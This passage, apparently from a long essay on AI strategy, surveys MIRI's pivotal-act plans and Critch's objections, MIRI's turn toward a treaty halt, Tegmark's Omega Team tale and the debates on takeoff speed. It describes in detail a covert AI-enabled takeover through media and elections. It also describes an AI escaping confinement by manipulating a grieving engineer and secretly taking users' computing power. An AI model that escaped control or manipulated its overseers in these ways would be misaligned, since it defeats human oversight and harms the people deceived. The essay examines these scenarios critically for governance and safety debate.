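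The same people could then veto human enhancement, mind uploading or the construction of a better AI. Yudkowsky worried that a bad command structure might permanently lose most of the future's value. He gave the example of a universe in which 99.9% of minds have no civil rights because somebody on Earth once decided that uploads weren't people. He therefore insisted on a commitment to the common good.

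Such an authority comes very close to Bostrom's singleton, because no rival could build an AI to challenge it. It might choose not to interfere with taxation or the allocation of territory, but it is hard to see who could stop it if it later decided to. The older version of the Arbital article listed a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology as a borderline pivotal event.

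The fifty uploaded researchers might make a standing authority unnecessary, since they could finish centuries of work before any rival got much further. But everyone else would depend on the good intentions of those fifty people and whoever ran their computers.

Limits on the AI may be difficult to define as well. In a discussion of the 2017 document, one researcher argued that a simple task "without undesirable side effects" isn't simple, because the word "undesirable" covers much of what people care about. An AI that pursued human goals in general might then be easier to specify than a limited one. Yudkowsky replied that it would be much harder to learn those goals reliably from training at safe levels of intelligence, where there is no sure test of what people want. Bensinger defended the limited kind on more practical grounds, arguing that even if it were harder in theory, nobody could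 get the other kind right within a year or two of learning how to build AGI.

### Critch's case against unilateral acts

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch is the best-known critic of pivotal acts. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) objected to AI developers planning to shut down all other projects by force, for instance by hacking them, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware or threatening to do so. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured this, though none of the successful AI companies seemed to favour it.

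Critch agreed that AGI could kill everyone and that, if the world let every project continue, one of them probably would. He denied that the first project to succeed should therefore attack the others. He argued that a company will probably have other surprising abilities before it has AGI, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

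Critch also thought that even intending such an act does harm. A company that plans to attack its neighbours has to hire people who will tolerate the plan, and such people tend to distrust outsiders and eventually one another. In a later post, he added that the head of the company would have to wonder whether an employee might secretly leave with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive. Rivals would hear of the intention from former staff, fear for their own safety and race harder.

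The 2013 model supports the point about racing, because a company that expects the winner to destroy its work has higher enmity. With two teams, no information and µ = 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from zero to one half. A pivotal act that would save the world if it succeeded could therefore make the world less safe for years beforehand.

Critch thought humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear weapons that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. But he objected to AI companies being the ones who plan to build and use them.

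One commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts usually do so because they have given up on persuading anyone else. The commenter argued that they can't leave the job to the United Nations if they see no way to make it care, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another commenter thought most of them would admit their strategy was unlikely to succeed but considered regulation even less likely to work. If so, the dispute is mostly about how well governments will respond to evidence, and MIRI later changed its mind on this.

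In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, written two months later, Critch proposed an alternative. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, had argued that there are no weak pivotal acts, and Critch agreed. According to this argument, nothing is both powerful enough to stop every other AGI project and weak enough to be safe for that reason alone. The minimal AGI of the 2017 chain would thus still be very dangerous. Critch concluded that no single actor should attempt the whole change, and that many institutions should bring it about piece by piece, which he called a pivotal process.

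Critch's example was an "AI immune system", in which several states and companies would make the internet much more secure and install a network of pulse emitters to physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. He granted that the example needed many more details before it could work, and that the coordination might fail.

Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are, and that a vague proposal only seems less frightening. Others doubted the technology, arguing that software able to recognise a rogue AI has to be complicated, so a clever AI might hack it, and that a false alarm could mean setting off a weapon on another country's territory.

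Yudkowsky was right that spreading the work among many actors doesn't make the result mild. A working immune system would still be a worldwide apparatus of surveillance and force. But it matters who controls it. If a dozen states each run a part, no small group can turn it against everyone else, and the states have at least agreed to it.

### Is it the right question, and would there be time?

Another critic wanted to drop the concept of a pivotal act. In his view, it replaces a messy problem, how to make AI development safer, with a tidier but harder one, how to find a single heroic act that fixes everything. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but most of the safety of nuclear plants comes from other measures. He also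 challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

A defender answered that AGI would be new, so the lack of precedents proves little. In his view, AGI destroys the world by default, and no gradual trend will lead to a good future without some major deliberate step. He argued that the clearly defined problem only looks harder because the difficulties of a concrete plan are easier to see than those of a vague hope.

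In the deck of cards analogy, eighty improvements of one percentage point each would raise the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90%, the same increase the pivotal card gives. The critic thought that most safety comes from improvements like these, while the defender thought that even many of them together would leave the acute risk period in place. The power plant comparison is somewhat misleading, because one operator controls all of a plant's layers of protection, whereas precautions at one AI company don't protect against a careless rival. But some protections, such as controls on advanced chips, cover every project at once, and nobody has shown that these can't add up.

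A successful act also might not gain much time. Even with every rival stopped, the people in charge may face other pressure to move on quickly to a much more powerful AI. In one writer's scenario, an AI shuts down all unauthorised projects with the UN Security Council's approval, and a global electorate then has to decide in a hurry what goals the more powerful AI should have. Most of the options are good, but one, a method of adding up people's preferences, has an unnoticed flaw that would cause humanity to die out contentedly over a few dozen generations.

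The example assumes time pressure without showing that it is likely, but it does show that the second step of MIRI's chain, the stable period, doesn't follow from the third. Others objected that an act which buys little time is by definition not pivotal. That isn't quite right, since the fifty researchers count as pivotal even though they might fail.

### MIRI's turn to an international halt

MIRI gave up on its own part of the plan first. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Yudkowsky was more pessimistic in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from late 2021. He thought that a handful of cooperating projects could not prevent somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone between three months and two years later, and that a handful of major governments could not either, unless they were willing to start nuclear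 wars over it.

In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy. As it explained in an update the following January, it had long put much more hope in a solution that relied on aligned AI, because an international ban was so obviously difficult. Then its hopes for technical solutions fell further, partly because GPT-4 was more capable than some of its staff had expected. At the same time, politicians and the public took warnings of extinction more seriously than it had expected. MIRI's first priority became an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. If governments weren't ready for that, they could at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later.

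MIRI chose policy work even though it thought success very unlikely, because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) similarly described MIRI as more hopeful about agreements only "relatively speaking". Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the January update. She thought that MIRI's advantage lay in research, and that influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus would achieve more over the next one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation.

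MIRI kept the second and third steps of the 2017 chain, since a halt is meant to end the acute risk period and give people time. It dropped the single project with secret methods and a long lead. In 2017 Yudkowsky had dismissed a global Manhattan Project for AGI as a fantasy, partly because he didn't trust the governments that would command it. A halt requires less of governments, because they only have to stop AI development, not run it.

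The idea of uploading researchers also remains, but it has a different place in the plan. According to the January update, Yudkowsky and Soares thought that people at their present ability level shouldn't attempt alignment at all. They wanted humanity to pursue cognitive enhancement first, for example through uploading, and let the smarter humans solve alignment. In the Arbital example, an AI provides the uploads, but now people would have to develop the technology themselves during the halt.

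By 2025 MIRI's governance team had rejected having one actor take charge. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its research agenda, sets out four scenarios. In the first, an actor uses its lead in advanced AI to try to control AI development worldwide; in the second, governments regulate lightly, much as they do today; and in the third, countries hold each other back with threats of sabotage. The team judged that all three carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. It favoured only the fourth, in which countries build an off switch and later agree to use it.

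In November 2025 the team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, but people could keep using today's AI. Countries that refused to join would be a problem, which MIRI discussed in a separate post that month. Unlike a pivotal act, a treaty has the consent of its members. But a halt only works if it covers every country, so the members would still have to impose it on any country that tried to build superintelligence outside the treaty.

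MIRI's position in 2026 is blunter than in 2017. On its website, MIRI writes that its efforts failed to prevent the current emergency, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved the alignment problem. Much of its work is now persuasion. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) described a MIRI campaign launched that November, with a video for cinemas and outdoor advertising planned in New York, and complained that the video never explains why superintelligence would threaten anyone.

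In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain that would prohibit superintelligent AI. When the treaty proposal appeared in a conference volume in July 2026, Scher and colleagues judged that it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but that the political will did not yet exist. They also warned that new capabilities or new ways of developing AI could make it less effective. A MIRI analysis from December 2025 estimated that better algorithms might cut the computing power needed to match an existing AI system by a factor of 60 each year. At that rate, work that takes a huge data centre today would need about 1/3,600 of the computing power two years later, and inspectors would find it much harder to spot.

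## The Omega Team in Tegmark's Life 3.0

The prelude to *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a popular book about the future of AI, tells the fictional story of the Omega Team. The leading project in MIRI's chain was supposed to stop its rivals and then leave the large decisions to everyone else, whereas the Omega Team continues until it governs the planet. Tegmark gives dates and sums of money for many of the steps, so readers can check whether they are consistent.

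### Three months to $100 million a day

The Omegas are a research group inside a company that sells ordinary AI products. Their AI, Prometheus, is still far behind people in many areas, including social skills, but they have made it very good at programming AI systems because they believe Good's argument. They start it at nine on a Friday morning. At first it is slightly worse at the job than they are, but much faster. It finishes its first redesign by ten. Version 5, at two in the afternoon, far exceeds their benchmarks, and by nightfall they have version 10 and are ready to make money.

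The Omegas begin with Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace where people earn small sums for online chores such as transcribing audio. Prometheus can do about half the types of task acceptably. It writes a small program for each of these types that does only that kind of task, and the Omegas run copies on computers rented from Amazon. Each dollar they spend on rent brings in more than two dollars about eight hours later, and they reinvest the money.

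Money that doubles every eight hours grows by about 9% an hour and eightfold in a day. Tegmark doesn't say how much the Omegas start with, but $18,000 would be enough for them to earn the $1 million they make on Sunday. It would double six times between Friday evening and Sunday night, and the last three doublings would bring in about that amount.

Eightfold daily growth can't last long, because at that rate $1 million would exceed the annual output of the world economy in nine days. The Omegas stop increasing their earnings at about $1 million a day because they are running out of tasks and earning more would attract attention.

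The team next considers the stock market, but new regulations limit what they can do there, and they expect to earn more by selling their own products. Using Prometheus to hack companies for inside information would be too conspicuous. Computer games look better, because they think Prometheus could make a hit in 24 hours with $1 million of computing, and that it might earn $250 million in a week. That would double their money eight times in eight days, a return of about 3% an hour. The team's security specialist talks them out of it because a game could give Prometheus a way to escape.

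The Omega Team turns to making films. On Sunday night they watch the first one, an animated comedy that used up most of that day's earnings. The following Friday they open a streaming site, where the first episode of each series is free and the rest cost 49 cents each. The site takes in $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three months. At 49 cents each, $100 million is about 200 million paid episodes a day.

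| Source of income | Time to double | Growth per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 8 hours | 9% |
| Computer games (planned, then abandoned) | 1 day | 3% |
| Streaming site, from the first month to the third | 18 days | 0.16% |
| Ordinary investment at 9% a year | 8 years | 0.001% |

(The streaming figure is for revenue and the others are for money invested, so the comparison is rough.)

Growth slows a great deal once the Omegas need an audience, even though their AI keeps improving. Prometheus soon learns to simulate actors who look exactly like real people, but the Omegas deliberately stick to animation because somebody would ask who the actors were.

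After three months, the site's revenue is equivalent to $36.5 billion a year. That is huge for a small team but only about 1/2,000 of the world economy, so Christiano's objection to small projects still applies. To rule the world, the Omegas need something they can't buy directly with their income from cartoons.

### Technology, news and elections

The Omegas turn to hardware and inventions. They hire scientists and engineers at several sites and give them research reports written by Prometheus, pretending that colleagues at other sites wrote them. Prometheus has already worked out the next steps, so progress depends on how quickly people can understand and build things. For this reason, Prometheus favours tools that are quick to learn and help with making better tools. Within two years the teams are producing far better computer hardware than anyone else has.

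The Omegas use that hardware only to upgrade Prometheus. The public sees other products from companies the Omegas secretly own: a battery that charges in under a minute, cheap solar panels with twice the usual efficiency, wire that superconducts at room temperature, and robots that gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, transport and farming.

Tegmark mostly assumes away the problem of slow experiments. He explains that ordinary research takes years because of trial and error, and that Prometheus needs much less of it. This is plausible for software and perhaps for some engineering, but less so for medicine, and the new cancer drug in the story still has to go through clinical trials.

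The companies spend much of their profit on community projects, often hiring people who lost their jobs to Omega products. They also give generously to local politicians and make sure the politicians get credit.

Within a year of the launch, the Omegas open free news channels around the world, without advertising and at a deliberate loss. Good local reporting wins viewers' trust. In a divided country, each political faction gets its own channel, and the channels appear to be separately owned. Where the government censors the news, the channels comply, following the private slogan "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth." Prometheus also advises on whom to bribe. Rival broadcasters can't compete with a free product, and many sell to buyers that the Omegas secretly own.

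The Omegas begin persuading viewers only after about two years, once they have largely gained the viewers' trust. The channels tone down old hatreds and run sympathetic stories about the other side. Omega companies also sell or give away excellent online courses. Some of these use a series of videos, each of which shifts viewers' opinions a little and makes them want to watch the next.

The channels also campaign against the danger of nuclear war, and governments come under pressure to shrink their arsenals and take missiles off high alert. The Omegas avoid nuclear retaliation by first persuading people that the weapons are unnecessary.

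### Seven popular slogans

Political commentators notice growing support for a programme with seven parts:

1. Democracy
2. Tax cuts
3. Cuts in government social services
4. Cuts in military spending
5. Free trade
6. Open borders
7. Socially responsible companies

The hidden aim of the Omegas' political agenda is to weaken every existing centre of power. The second to sixth items on the agenda weaken the state, and companies take over services that governments used to provide. More democracy helps whoever has the most influence over voters. Business leaders lose ground because they can't compete with Prometheus, and parties and churches lose ground because they can't match the Omegas' media.

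The programme also divides the opposition. The right has long wanted lower taxes, but the tax cuts mostly help the firms that are putting its supporters out of business. The left objects to free trade and smaller public services but likes the military cuts and the fall in poverty. Industries that might have joined forces instead compete for government bailouts, and the media portray them as dinosaurs. Events move too fast for anyone to organise a response.

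Most voters think that life is getting better. Tegmark explains that the poorest half of humanity had received only about 4% of the world's income, so the Omegas could win these people over with a modest share of their profits. In a world economy of roughly $80 trillion, 4% is $3.2 trillion. Raising those incomes by a quarter would cost $800 billion a year, more than twenty times the streaming site's revenue after three months. The strategy could work only once the technology companies were earning enormous sums.

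Parties that adopt the seven slogans keep winning elections with candidates whom Prometheus has chosen and groomed. An international group of companies then founds the Humanitarian Alliance to coordinate the community projects. Its budget grows larger than all governments' budgets combined, and many people feel more loyal to it than to their own country. The Alliance gradually becomes a world government.

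The Omegas take over without a world war, but not entirely peacefully. They use coups and mass uprisings to remove a few dictators and others who resist violently and refuse bribes. Voters elsewhere don't really consent to the takeover, since they don't know who owns their news, who picked their candidates or what the programme is for.

### What outsiders have to miss

Almost every part of the plan fails if people find out who is behind it. The table lists the main methods of secrecy and what others would have to overlook for each to work.

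| What the Omegas do | What others must fail to notice |
|---|---|
| Let colleagues think they are dreamers, and tell their families they are on a weekend retreat | The company's own research group has achieved its goal |
| Open thousands of Mechanical Turk accounts for invented people | Amazon is renting computers to the same group that it is paying for the tasks |
| Credit the films to small studios in places such as Yakutsk in Siberia and Tiruchchirappalli in India | Nobody has ever met the animators |
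| Hire real screenwriters and a maze of subcontractors as cover | All these people together could not have made so many films |
| Build data centres through shell companies that seem unrelated | The staff never meet a customer, and the sites have much in common |
| Pass off Prometheus's reports as the work of other laboratories | The scientists there did not write them |
| Keep the best hardware for Prometheus | The engineers who built it know of computers that nobody can buy |
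| Hold companies, patents and news channels through intermediaries | Businesses all over the world, including supposed rivals, have the same owner |

Some of these deceptions are easier to believe than others. A weekend away is easy to hide. The false research reports seem much more likely to be exposed, because scientists who receive a brilliant result usually want to talk to whoever found it. Concealing who owns the companies requires a team of lawyers, so several people outside the original group know at least part of the secret.

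When the films succeed, some outsiders speculate that the company has a very powerful AI. The Omegas respond with a disinformation campaign that Tegmark calls only "fairly successful", but nobody with the power to act follows up the suspicion later in the story.

### The cost of keeping Prometheus confined

The Omegas also have to protect themselves from their own AI, because they don't know how its goals will change as it improves. They keep the main system in a locked room with no internet connection. It learns from a stored copy of much of the web and can send messages and documents only to one computer that the team controls.

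Prometheus's programs for Mechanical Turk have to run on Amazon's machines, so the Omegas put each one inside a simulated computer called Pandora's Box. A transcription program receives one audio file and outputs one text document. The Omegas then erase its memory and reinstall it, so it can't learn from one task to the next.

Such a box doesn't suit games, which need full use of the player's computer. A curious player might also take the code apart and find the box. The Omegas therefore give up a games business they expected to earn $10 billion before long, and the rest of the software market, worth hundreds of billions. They also refuse to build robotic factories under Prometheus's direct control, so the hardware has to wait for human engineers.

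The confinement has an obvious weakness, because a person can understand every word of a document and still be manipulated by it. The Omegas think films and documents are safe because people can understand them. But Prometheus is learning to persuade the whole world, and they read its advice every day. It also designs the new data centres in detail, and they rely on its plan for almost everything else. If it tried to mislead them, they probably wouldn't notice.

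### Tegmark's own variations

Tegmark agreed that the confinement would probably fail. In chapter 4 of *Life 3.0*, he criticised the Omegas' plan and changed parts of it to see what else might happen.

In one version, the plan works but the CEO has, or develops once in power, aims like Hitler's or Stalin's. Prometheus can read every message and follow everyone's movements. The government makes people wear a bracelet that reports what they do and can hurt or kill them. Human police sometimes refuse to carry out atrocities, but an automated force would not, so Tegmark thought such a state would be almost impossible to overthrow. A CEO who didn't care about elections could also skip the years of persuasion and have Prometheus invent weapons that nobody else understood.

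In another version, armed federal agents raid the company, arrest the Omegas and take Prometheus for the government. The raiders might even be foreign agents or a competitor's men in disguise. Tegmark conceded that such a large project would be hard to hide from state surveillance even with 2017 technology, and that advances in AI might make hiding it harder still. This concession matters because the original story depends on keeping the project hidden for years.

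In a third version, the AI, Prometheus, takes over instead of the Omegas. It could want to escape without being resentful or malicious. Tegmark asks readers to imagine that a disease has killed everyone else over the age of five, and that small children have locked them in a cell and told them to help humanity flourish. The children fear an escape, so they veto most of the useful suggestions. An adult who sincerely wanted to help would still try to get out, because the work would go much faster outside. For the same reason, an AI with the goal of helping humanity might see the Omegas as an obstacle.

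The argument works for an AI that pursues a goal as fast as it can and is free to choose the means. It is less convincing for an AI trained to refuse certain means, or for one that only answers questions, which is roughly how the Omegas in the prelude think of Prometheus.

In Tegmark's main example of an escape, Prometheus identifies the team member who is easiest to manipulate, a man whose wife has recently died, and speaks to him through a simulation of her. It makes the simulation with the film technology that the Omegas considered safe.

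Once free, Prometheus follows much the same plan as the Omegas but without their caution. It starts with no money and no computers of its own, earns its first million dollars on Mechanical Turk in a day, and then sells the games that the Omegas had been afraid to sell. The games bring in $250 million in the first week and secretly use a fifth of the players' processing power. Prometheus soon has robot factories in secret locations. The comparison shows that the Omegas' takeover took many years largely because of their own precautions.

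All these versions have a takeoff that lasts days and end with one power in control. Tegmark noted that experts disagreed about whether either was likely, and explained why control by one power might depend on a fast takeoff. The Omegas double their money so quickly only because they have a monopoly. If other companies had software that could do the tasks on Mechanical Turk, competition would push the price of those tasks almost to zero, and the Omegas would lose their first source of money. They would lose their income from films and inventions in the same way.

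A fast takeoff in turn depends on what the next improvement requires. Writing new software can take minutes, while building new hardware can take months or years. The Omegas have what Bostrom called a hardware overhang, because they made up for poor early software with many computers. Prometheus can therefore improve a lot by rewriting its code before it needs better hardware. It can also learn from text it has not yet read, though this argument has held up as poorly as Bostrom's similar one about reading.

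The outcome also depends on how much the AI costs to run. Suppose the first human-level AI costs $1 million for each hour of human-level work. Its makers would keep paying human programmers to improve it until the AI cost less than a programmer's wage. They would then hand the work to the AI and buy more computing, and an intelligence explosion might follow. If the price took years to fall that far, other projects would have time to catch up.

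Even a winner might struggle to keep control of the world. A signal needs about a tenth of a second to travel around the Earth and back, which is a long time for a fast computer, so a planet-wide AI would have to leave many decisions to its parts. Before its escape, Tegmark's Prometheus worries about how to stop those parts from rebelling. Palladium later raised a similar objection to permanent singletons, although Tegmark treated the problem as open. He also thought a single world government could probably be stable with existing technology if everyone already shared a language, culture and standard of living, but that the world's actual population might be unable or unwilling to reach that state.

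### What the tale was for

Tegmark did not offer the story as a forecast. In chapter 4 he wrote that extreme scenarios were worth studying even if they weren't the most likely, because people who can't rule them out need time to take precautions. He added that they mainly show "we're pretty clueless" about what will happen.

He also wanted to change what people feared. In an interview, Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, he said people were too preoccupied with robots, when intelligence was what mattered. The tale makes this point well, since Prometheus can take over without a body, as long as people act on its advice. He also said that he wrote the tale before the rest of the book and meant it for chapter 4, but his editor suggested opening with it.

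The story ends with the Omegas in power. Tegmark asks what their plan was and says in chapter 4 that he doesn't know. Chapter 5 describes a dozen possible futures. In one, the Omegas hand control to a Prometheus that has learned to want a flourishing human society. In another, an AI called the gatekeeper interferes only to stop anyone from building a second superintelligence. The gatekeeper is much like Goertzel's AGI Nanny, but without the promise that it is temporary.

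### What reviewers objected to

Robin Hanson criticized the story's premise in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias ("foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff). In Hanson's reading, Tegmark supposes that there is a simple, undiscovered design that lets a computer become better at thinking in general, and only then apply that ability to films, business or politics. Hanson objects that people mostly learn particular skills, and that students struggle to apply what they learned in a lecture to even a slightly different exam question. He adds that technology has usually advanced in small steps, with only modest gaps between competing teams.

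Hanson accepted that a team could stay ahead if it found a way to grow fast enough and kept it secret, but we can infer little from this about how likely a team is to find one. Humanity's long, slow trend toward cooperation over larger distances also doesn't show that one AI will suddenly take charge. These are good objections to treating the tale as probable, and chapter 4 doesn't resolve them, since most of its arguments are conditional.

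Hanson was wrong, however, to write that Prometheus learns its first paid tasks without vast amounts of hardware. Tegmark gives it a large custom-built cluster and explains that the fast takeoff depends on that hardware. Later AI has partly supported both Hanson and Tegmark. General training did produce systems that can write, program and translate, as Tegmark's story needs, but it took immense amounts of data and computing, and several companies learned to do it.

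Leonardo Impett, in the New Left Review essay *Prometheus Wired*, likewise complained that Tegmark disregarded the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence. He added that many AI researchers would doubt that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without physically interacting with it. This doubt is weaker now that language models have learned a great deal from text. Impett also thought the book neglected AI's role in global capitalism. That criticism fits the tale well, because a private company ends up running the world and Tegmark hardly discusses who owns the company.

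Mind Matters' *How AI could run the world* (2018) objected that Tegmark never explains why Prometheus would want anything or have a plan. In the prelude, Prometheus doesn't need to want anything, because the Omegas have the ambition and ask it for plans. The objection has more force against the scenario in which Prometheus escapes, but Tegmark's example of an adult locked up by children is an answer to it.

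In a passage quoted by Mind Matters, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that society will change completely long before superintelligence arrives. He thought fairly crude AI could predict people's feelings and manipulate their desires well enough to make elections and free markets obsolete. If so, the Omegas' persuasion campaign might not need an AI as advanced as Prometheus, but several companies and governments could then run rival campaigns aimed at the same voters. In *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*, a version of his review published in Gulf News, Harari also complained that AI had hardly registered in politics, and such inattention would help a group like the Omegas.

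Others were less interested in the mechanism. In *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, the physicist Keating (2018) found the opening vivid enough for a screenplay but asked what would happen if two AIs fought over scarce resources. In *When Machines Run Amok*, Rose (2017) thought the whole exercise seemed "divorced from reality" because Tegmark neither defended nor rejected most of his futures. Readers who want probabilities will agree with Rose, but the tale is specific enough to be useful to those who want to know what a takeover would require.

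### Which of the seven assumptions the tale makes

The tale makes the first six assumptions and leaves the seventh open. A very fast takeoff normally makes the assumptions about secrecy, rivals and governments easier to believe, but the tale unusually combines one with a slow takeover. Prometheus takes off in a day, and the Omegas then need years to take over because they are so afraid of being exposed and of Prometheus escaping. The story therefore has to assume that they stay hidden throughout those years and that nobody else builds a similar system.

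This makes the second assumption particularly hard to accept. The Omegas fear that somebody less idealistic will build general AI first, which suggests that others are close, yet no competitor appears in the years that follow. Tegmark could have had Prometheus sabotage the other projects or hire away their researchers, but he doesn't mention either.

Tegmark supports the assumption that an AI advantage can be converted into power with more detail than Bostrom did. Each step funds the next, and most steps rely on things people already do, such as watching films, changing jobs and voting. The least plausible parts are how quickly the inventions arrive and how easily one owner comes to dominate the news in almost every country.

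The Omegas are willing to use their power because the CEO picked them for ambition and idealism, and none of them ever leaves, reveals the secret or turns against the rest. Their conquest is also nearly bloodless, which Bostrom thought would make it more tempting. Others react weakly because they are divided and confused, and many are better off. This explanation is believable for voters but less so for intelligence agencies, whose interest the CEO had feared from the start.

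The prelude ends when the Omegas win, so it doesn't show whether their power lasts. The police state in chapter 4 might last indefinitely, but the Omegas could also lose power to Prometheus, and Prometheus could lose control of its own parts.

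## Could one project pull that far ahead? The dispute up to 2019 and the leads measured since

The Omega Team never meets a serious competitor. In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky held a debate on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, mainly about whether a real project could get that far ahead. Hanson expected AI to improve through many small innovations that would spread across the whole economy, while Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to carry one team's AI far past everyone else's. Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo later made the disagreement more precise, and since 2025 researchers have measured some of the leads that earlier writers could only guess at.

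### A feedback loop or a growing economy

Yudkowsky argued that AI would differ from everything before it because it could rewrite its own methods of thinking, and so become better at making further improvements. Evolution built human brains, and human brains built science, but science has not yet rebuilt the brain. He compared an AI's self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the interest is spent, the total received grows linearly (y = m·t), but if it is reinvested, growth is exponential (dy/dt = m·y).

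Yudkowsky didn't think such equations could predict an AI's progress, but he expected that progress either to stall or to explode. He compared it to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows or dies away depending on how many new neutrons each neutron releases on average. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction averaging 0.9994 shrinks to about 1/400 of its original size, while one averaging 1.0006 grows about 400-fold. A gradual takeoff would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, and Yudkowsky compared this to flying through a keyhole.

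Bostrom's later equation, dI/dt = O/R, suggests that moderate growth is possible under a wider range of conditions than the keyhole image implies. Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the design effort applied to improving it, and R is how strongly it resists improvement. If the system does all its own design work and R rises as any positive power of I, up to the first, growth neither stalls nor explodes. For example, if R rises as the square root of I, intelligence grows roughly with the square of time. Yudkowsky could answer that even this might be too fast for people to follow, since computers work so much faster than brains, but the bond and nuclear pile analogies can't settle how fast growth would be.

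He also thought that extra hardware could cause a sudden jump. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to make the improvements it has already planned. It then breaks into badly defended computers across the internet and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast, the planned improvements take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement applies to a much larger system.

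Hanson based his answer on the history of economic growth. He thought that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry had sped up growth by roughly similar factors, and that farming and industry came from innovations that built up across whole societies. He thought AI might well speed up growth again, but doubted that one small team would get most of the benefit. To do so, the team would have to become better than everyone else combined at innovating or at stealing, and everyone else would have AI too. In a 2014 post, he compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and imagining a single blacksmith forging it and using it to rule the town.

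The debate therefore depended on how easily AIs could share their improvements. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard, because every project would build its AI differently. Two AIs that had both learned what an apple is would store the knowledge in different forms, and a change to one system's code would be useless in the other. Each AI's gains would therefore build on one another only within that AI. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start with many competing designs and then converge on a standard, and that groups that share improvements tend to beat those that work alone from scratch.

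Hanson has been mostly right about this. Nearly all leading language models use some version of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and ideas that work in one company's model often work in another's. But he also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture. That is much closer to how language models learn than the hand-built stores of knowledge he thought more promising. Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks, the type of system all these models use. He also suspected that a well-designed mind could match a human on an ordinary desktop computer, which would have made it impossible to keep track of the competitors.

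They also disagreed about whether sharing would be enough to prevent a single winner. Yudkowsky thought it might be enough with nanotechnology, where one competitor would otherwise pull ahead gradually through compound growth. But he thought AI progress came in sudden jumps, so even after everyone had shared everything, the next discovery might let whoever made it take over the world. In one of his examples, a state is the first to run human researchers as software, with a lead of only one day. If nanotechnology already exists, the researchers might upgrade themselves to a million times human speed within two hours. At that speed, they could do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day.

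Hanson wanted a much stronger argument before he would treat AI as a contest with one winner. Any large new technology can become such a contest if enough people believe that their rivals see it that way, and he worried that careless talk would spread this belief. The racing models support his worry, since in them more enmity between rivals usually leads to fewer precautions.

### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

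*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gave the gradual view a testable definition. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. World output now grows by about 3% a year, so it takes more than twenty years to double. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19% a year, and to double in one year, by 100%. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic change in history, and it could be over within a few years, a pace Bostrom would have called moderate.

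Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and it will have nearly as much effect on the world. Weaker systems will therefore have transformed the economy and the armed forces before anyone has a real AGI, and the leading project will face rivals with very good AI of their own. Christiano thought that people who expected a fast takeoff were picturing the world of 2018 with one superhuman machine added to it.

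Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the pattern. Their power jumped because a bomb with too little uranium to sustain a chain reaction hardly explodes at all. He wrote that equally strong reasons to expect a jump in AI would largely persuade him, but that he hadn't found any. So the Manhattan Project, the early writers' favourite precedent, may be a poor guide to AI, because the sudden jump that makes it such a striking story depended on the physics of the bomb.

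The best argument Christiano knew against his view was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, but only humans have built an advanced civilisation, which may mean that ability jumps once a mind passes some threshold. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, while developers will make each AI as useful as they can, so an AI at the equivalent stage would be nothing like a chimpanzee. He made a similar argument about self-improvement, saying that before an AI that improves itself quickly, there will be a worse one that improves itself more slowly.

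Christiano was far from certain. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The claim that worse versions come first has held up well, since each leading language model followed weaker ones that many people had already used. The economic half of the forecast has held up less well so far. AI systems now complete many tasks that take a skilled person a day, but world output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year. If this continues, an extremely capable AI could arrive in an economy that has hardly changed, and its owners would face weaker opposition than Christiano expected.

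### A short lead in fast times

Some people took Christiano's view to mean that no single project could win. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disagreed in a September 2019 post for AI Impacts. He accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even so, he put the chance that one project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

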